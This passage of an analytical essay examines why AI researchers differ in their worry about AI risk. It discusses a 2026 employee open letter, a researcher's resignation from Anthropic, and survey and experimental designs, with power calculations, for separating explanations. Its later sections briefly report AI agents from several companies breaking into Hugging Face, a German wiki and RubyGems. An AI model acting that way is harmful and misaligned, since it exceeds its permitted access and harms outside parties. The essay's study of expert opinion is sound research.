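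There is also a limit to how much of the difference narrow work can explain. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had hardly thought about AI risk gave the same median risk of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall. Specialisation may well keep researchers from raising the subject, but they don't seem to consider the danger absurd when somebody else raises it.

A related possibility is that people who worry about AI risk may now be less likely to become mainstream AI researchers. By 2018, someone who feared that neural networks would end in disaster had a reason to avoid the field or go into safety research. Hinton and Bengio didn't face that choice when they started, because the danger seemed too remote to matter. This is conjecture, and the companies that build the most powerful models are a counterexample, since some people who fear disaster work there.

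### The letter from AI company employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that AI, once it automates AI research, will outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace that research. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack.

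Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories came from nearly a dozen companies. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter doesn't record when each person entered the field, but the field has grown so much since 2012 that most of them must be newer researchers. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote beside her signature that she had worked in AI for a decade and that its speed had repeatedly surprised her. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

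In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reported that there were 1,224 signatures the day after the release. The post also gives a slightly earlier count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list for three companies' names and took their staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatories | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
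| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough. The staff numbers include people in sales, law and other non-research jobs. If half of Anthropic's employees did technical work and all the signatories came from that half, about 20% of the technical staff would have signed. Google's share could instead be too high, because the staff number seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while some signatories may work elsewhere in Google.

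Even exact shares wouldn't measure worry. Signing was voluntary and public, and some non-signers may never have seen the letter or may have wanted a stronger one. Signers weren't necessarily afraid of extinction. thezvi points out that the letter avoids describing the existential threat in full, which let people sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

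The differences between companies are hard to interpret too. Anthropic may attract more worried people than Google does, or its staff may have felt safer signing a letter that their chief executive had signed. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of pacing, so an employee of either company risked much less by signing than a lone critic would have.

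The letter is still strong evidence against the idea that salaries and shares keep newer researchers from voicing worry about control. Its signers included more than a thousand people who had both. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a personal loss, because what they asked for would require little sacrifice. If every company had to slow down together, none would fall behind its competitors.

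### Coxon's resignation

Coxon did accept a financial loss. He was 27 and specialised in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Several researchers had earlier resigned from other companies over safety, but they had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares.

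His case is nearly the opposite of Hinton's. He had no prize, no pension and most of his career ahead of him, so people don't have to be eminent or retired to speak out. He may still have had something to gain. Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and someone who has trained models at two leading companies can probably find other work. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise their value.

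The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, and we can't tell from one resignation how many of his colleagues agree. He told Mills he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

Coxon also contrasted his two employers in posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they have to get there first because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right about Anthropic, competition has given its researchers a reason to carry on despite the danger more than it has stopped them from seeing it.

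## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

Most of the evidence about the pioneers and their colleagues fits more than one explanation. Bengio's worry grew during the same months that GPT-4 came out, he shortened his forecasts, and he began to read seriously about AI safety, so his case alone can't show which of these mattered most. To tell the explanations apart, we need to look at cases where they make different predictions.

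The table lists each explanation's predictions for five kinds of observation. A filled circle (●) means that a survey or experiment already provides evidence about the prediction, and an open circle (○) means that only individual cases do. Neither circle means that the prediction came true.

| Explanation | Worry by seniority in a random sample | The same, among people with equal alignment knowledge | Randomised teaching about alignment | Leaving a company or gaining tenure | A jump in AI capability |
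|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance and selective attention | No gap ● | No gap | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| Knowledge of alignment | Senior people worry more, if they know more ● | Gap disappears | Worry rises ● | No change ○ | Little change ● |
| Expectations of capability | Senior people worry more, if they expect more ● | Gap remains | Little change ● | No change ○ | Worry rises ● |
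| Incentives | Senior people worry more, or say so more ● | Gap remains | Little change ● | Worry rises, or people voice it more ○ | Little change ● |
| Temperament | Only early backers of neural networks worry more | The same | Little change ● | No change ○ | Little change ● |

Comparing senior and junior researchers is the easiest of these studies to run, but it distinguishes poorly between the explanations because three of them predict a gap in the same direction. The AI Impacts survey found almost no gap by PhD date, which counts against all three unless the founders differ from other veterans in what they know, expect or stand to lose.

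Nobody has yet compared senior and junior researchers who know the same amount about alignment. AI Impacts could make a rough comparison without a new survey, because it already asks people how long they have worked in their field and how much they have thought about smarter-than-human machines. How much someone has thought about the subject is an imperfect measure of how much they know.

The evidence on teaching comes from Field's experiment, which was too small, and from the Harvard event, which had no control group. The event's organisers also waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known about the arguments beforehand, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* explains. By then, an hour with Soares could easily have changed what people meant by "a moderate amount".

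Departures from companies are hard to interpret because worry often causes them. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already moving too fast, according to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. SMARTmania reported that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both would seem to have become worried once they were free of their employers, although they were worried before they left.

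A better test would use changes that researchers don't choose, such as layoffs. The date when employees first own their shares might also work, since their contract and starting date determine it. An anonymous survey could compare staff three months short of that date with staff three months past it. If fear of losing the shares had been making people less worried, the second group should be more worried.

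### Age, generation and the year of the survey

Suppose a survey in 2026 found that 60-year-old researchers worry more than 30-year-olds. Perhaps people become more worried as they get older, or perhaps researchers who trained before the boom learned something that later students didn't. A single survey can't decide between these, because

age = survey year − birth year

and everyone answered in the same year. All the 60-year-olds were born in about 1966, so we can't find any who belong to a later generation.

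Repeating the survey in 2036 would give us 60-year-olds born in 1976 to compare with the first group. But AI will have changed in the meantime, and that could change everyone's worry. Consider two accounts, with invented numbers:

- Each year of age adds half a percentage point to a person's p(doom). Generation and the state of AI make no difference.
- Age makes no difference. Each later year of birth takes off half a point, and each calendar year adds half a point for everybody as AI advances.

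Under both accounts, the 60-year-olds are 15 points above the 30-year-olds in 2026, and every individual rises by five points over the next ten years. The accounts make the same predictions for any respondent in any year, so no number of repeated surveys could tell them apart.

We would need an assumption from outside the data. For example, we might assume that the boom changed newcomers abruptly, while ageing changes people gradually. Then we could compare people who started a PhD in 2010 with people who started in 2014, since four years of ageing should matter little. But neural networks were in fashion by 2014, so the later group may have differed from the start.

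People who enter AI late can help separate the effects of age and year of entry. One survey can include a 50-year-old who entered in 1998 and another who entered in 2018, who belong to different generations of researchers. But this comparison doesn't separate year of entry from experience, because years of experience are the survey year minus the year of entry.

Surveying the same people each time would also help. AI Impacts draws up a new list of authors for each round, so researchers who stop publishing drop off it. If worried researchers left this way, the survey would show worry falling even if nobody had changed their mind.

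### A more useful survey

A single study could fill several columns of the table. It would start with a random sample of recent authors at the main AI venues and record each person's citations and years since the doctorate from public sources. It should also count their papers on neural networks from before 2012, because seniority is only a rough stand-in for having helped found deep learning. The 5,000 machine-learning scientists whose careers Bao and colleagues traced would be a good group to search for more people with such early papers.

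The study would test people's knowledge of alignment rather than have them rate it themselves. One multiple-choice question could be why, according to the instrumental convergence argument, a system built only to win chess games would resist being switched off, with fear of death as a wrong answer. The test must cover what the argument claims, not whether it is correct, so that LeCun could get full marks and still reject the conclusion. Participants would also mark which technical terms they know, and a made-up term in the list would show how many claim to know things they don't.

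AI Impacts tests its survey questions on volunteers who think aloud while answering. This matters even more for a knowledge test than for an opinion survey, because a researcher who knows the argument under another name might otherwise fail.

Respondents would also give their employer, any shares they hold and whether they could keep those shares if they left. They would say when they expect human-level AI and how far beyond that level they expect AI to go. Their answers would be anonymous, but a final question would ask if they were willing to state the same view under their own name. If incentives mainly affect what people say, worried newcomers should say no more often than worried professors. Tracking anonymous respondents over time is awkward, but an outside body could hold the list that links names to answers.

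Measuring worry by p(doom) alone would be a mistake, because two people with the same vague fear might write down 2% and 20%. The study should also ask what pace of AI development they want and whether the danger has affected their choice of work. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that p(doom) figures come from no validated model and give vague intuitions a false air of precision. It objects to governments treating the figures as forecasts. This study would use them only to measure opinion, which they could do even if every one were wrong.

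Some people will reasonably refuse to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%. Others called the risk low, and a third group said too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. If the study forced that last group to choose a percentage, it would record opinions they don't hold.

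### A ten-point gap that shrinks to four

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the study finds 52% of senior researchers and 42% of newcomers are worried. The organisers then divide both groups by their scores on the knowledge test.

| | Share who pass the test | Worried, among those who pass | Worried, among those who fail | Worried overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | 60% | 64% | 34% | 52% |
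| Newcomers | 40% | 60% | 30% | 42% |

The gap between senior researchers and newcomers is four points both among people who pass and among people who fail. The other six points arise because a larger share of senior researchers pass, and people who pass worry more. This doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge of alignment explains 60% of the gap.

The same table could arise even if knowledge had no effect on worry. As with Field's correlation, senior researchers may have worried first, perhaps because they expect faster progress, and read about alignment afterward. Holding the scores constant would then make the gap look smaller without explaining it. Or an old interest in human-level AI might have led some people both to read about alignment and to worry, in which case that interest would explain the six points.

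The remaining four points are just as hard to interpret. A short test measures knowledge imperfectly, so some senior researchers who passed may know much more than the newcomers who passed. If so, knowledge could account for more than six points.

An experiment can check whether knowledge causes the difference. If it does, teaching the people who failed the test until they could pass should raise the share who worry from about 30% to about 60%. The organisers could randomly assign half of them to a short course on alignment and the other half to an equally long course on an unrelated subject, then question everyone a month later. The alignment course should cover LeCun's replies as well as Russell's arguments.

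If people who learned the arguments didn't become more worried, that would be strong evidence against the knowledge explanation, no matter how much the gap in the table had shrunk.

### How many people would it take?

Suppose that 40% of newcomers and 55% of senior researchers are really worried. A study with 80% power would detect that difference four times out of five. Testing at the 5% level means that, if there were no difference, the study would wrongly report one only once in 20 times. With *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the two shares and *p* for their average, the number of people needed in each group is

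*n* = [1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]<sup>2</sup> ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

For 40% and 55% this comes to about 173 people per group, or 346 in all.

Smaller gaps need many more people.

| Comparison | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% (the teaching experiment, if everyone on the course learns) | 42 |
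| 40% and 55% | 173 |
| 42% and 52% (the worked example) | 390 |
| 45% and 50% | 1,565 |

Field had about 22 people for each passage, roughly half the number required for even the first of these. The last row would require more people than the 2,778 who answered the largest AI Impacts survey.

No survey can recruit 173 founders of deep learning. If we treat the ten on the wider list as a sample of how founding a field affects people, four worried out of ten is consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 74%. A study therefore has to measure seniority on a scale, such as years since the doctorate, and test whether worry rises with it. Every respondent then contributes, and nobody has to decide who counts as a pioneer. If seniority followed a bell curve and worry rose steadily with it, splitting people at the median would lose about 36% of the information, so about 220 people measured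 on the scale would provide as much information as 346 split into two groups.

But the study would then test a claim about researchers in general. It could show whether the founders are about as worried as other people with similar experience or far more worried, but ten founders would be too few to show why.

Money might be better spent on raising the response rate than on inviting more people. AI Impacts mentions a cost of about $100,000 for paying respondents. For roughly the same sum, a study could invite 1,560 randomly chosen authors and offer each $125. If half accepted, the study would have the 780 respondents needed for the worked example, and far less room for non-response bias than a survey that 85% or 90% of people don't answer. The assumption that $125 would persuade half of them is a guess, which a small trial could test.

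### The 2026 incidents as a before-and-after test

The AI agents' break-ins in the summer of 2026 look like a natural experiment because they gave researchers new evidence about AI without changing anyone's age or temperament. If people worry because of how capable they expect AI to become, worry should have risen most among those who had thought such agents were years away.

However, the news of these incidents came out in stages, as The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* describes. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in late July, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In late August investigators showed that the original attack had been much larger than outsiders had realised. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also hacked a German wiki and targeted RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry uses. A survey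 in mid-August would have come after some of this news and before the rest.

Other events in the same weeks could have changed people's minds too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Coxon resigned a week later, and Amodei called for a slowdown that Saturday. A researcher who expressed more worry that month could have been reacting to the break-ins, to Astra's abilities or to Coxon's arguments, or she might have been worried all along and felt able to say so once famous people had.

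There are surveys from both sides of the summer, but no two match.

The earlier polls include the December 2024 AI Impacts survey and a survey of AI researchers reported by Tech Brew (2025). The Delphi study of 272 experts ran its three rounds in late 2025, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. YouGov polled 1,770 American adults in October 2025, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The later polls are the Cybernews survey of October 2026 and one of American voters that thezvi quotes from the pollster David Shor.

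| Survey | When | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | AI authors | 51% gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment | Portfolio.hu |
| Researcher survey | Reported April 2025 | AI researchers | 40% said AI shouldn't develop as quickly as possible, 29% were for it | Tech Brew |
| YouGov | October 2025 | US adults | 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity | SmarterArticles |
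| Delphi study | Late 2025 | AI experts | 18 of 24 risks judged more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 | IDM |
| Voter poll | After Coxon's resignation | US voters | 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | thezvi |
| Cybernews | 1–9 October 2026 | AI researchers | Over 40% gave at least 10% to a catastrophe this century | Alliancy |

The surveys in this table asked different questions, so the table doesn't show that researchers' worry fell, from 51% to just over 40%, or that the public's rose, from 53% to 64%. The AI Impacts figure combines questions with and without a time limit, while Cybernews asked only about this century. The later voter question is easier to agree with than the earlier one, because AI "could" pose a threat to people's survival without destroying them.

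The answers on pace have the same problem. About 55% of respondents in the Cybernews survey wanted a slowdown or a pause, while 40% in Tech Brew's report opposed going as fast as possible. These figures can't be compared, because a person can oppose maximum speed and be content with the current pace, as a quarter of the Cybernews respondents were.

Even with identical questions, the Cybernews sample would be too small to tell reliably whether senior researchers and newcomers reacted differently. Splitting the 103 respondents in half leaves about 50 in each group, and the survey could reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more. The sample could test the capability explanation only slightly better. Playtech.ro reports that 22.3% of the respondents think AGI already exists, and one could check whether they are more worried than the others, but they are only about 23 people.

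Public attention certainly changed. Shor found that the importance voters give to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Some experts also report changing their minds. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano said he "now sees" a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano is only one person, but he had worked on alignment for years, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why he hadn't seen that risk before.

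A survey already running when news breaks can measure the change more directly. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected predictions of AI progress from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model during those weeks, so Dean and Lifland could compare answers from before and after the announcement. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who answer on the first day may differ from people who answer after several reminders. AI Impacts was also running a survey in December 2024 and might be able to make the same comparison for researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if enough replies came in after the announcement.

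For the summer of 2026, the best chance of telling the explanations apart is to question experts who have already been surveyed. The organisers of the Delphi study could do this. The Forecasting Research Institute is even better placed, because it asked its panel about an AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, only weeks before the first disclosure. It could repeat the question now and check whether the people who had expected slow progress changed their answers most, as the capability explanation predicts. If private answers had barely changed while public warnings multiplied, that would favour the incentive explanation, since the summer would mainly have changed what researchers were willing to say.
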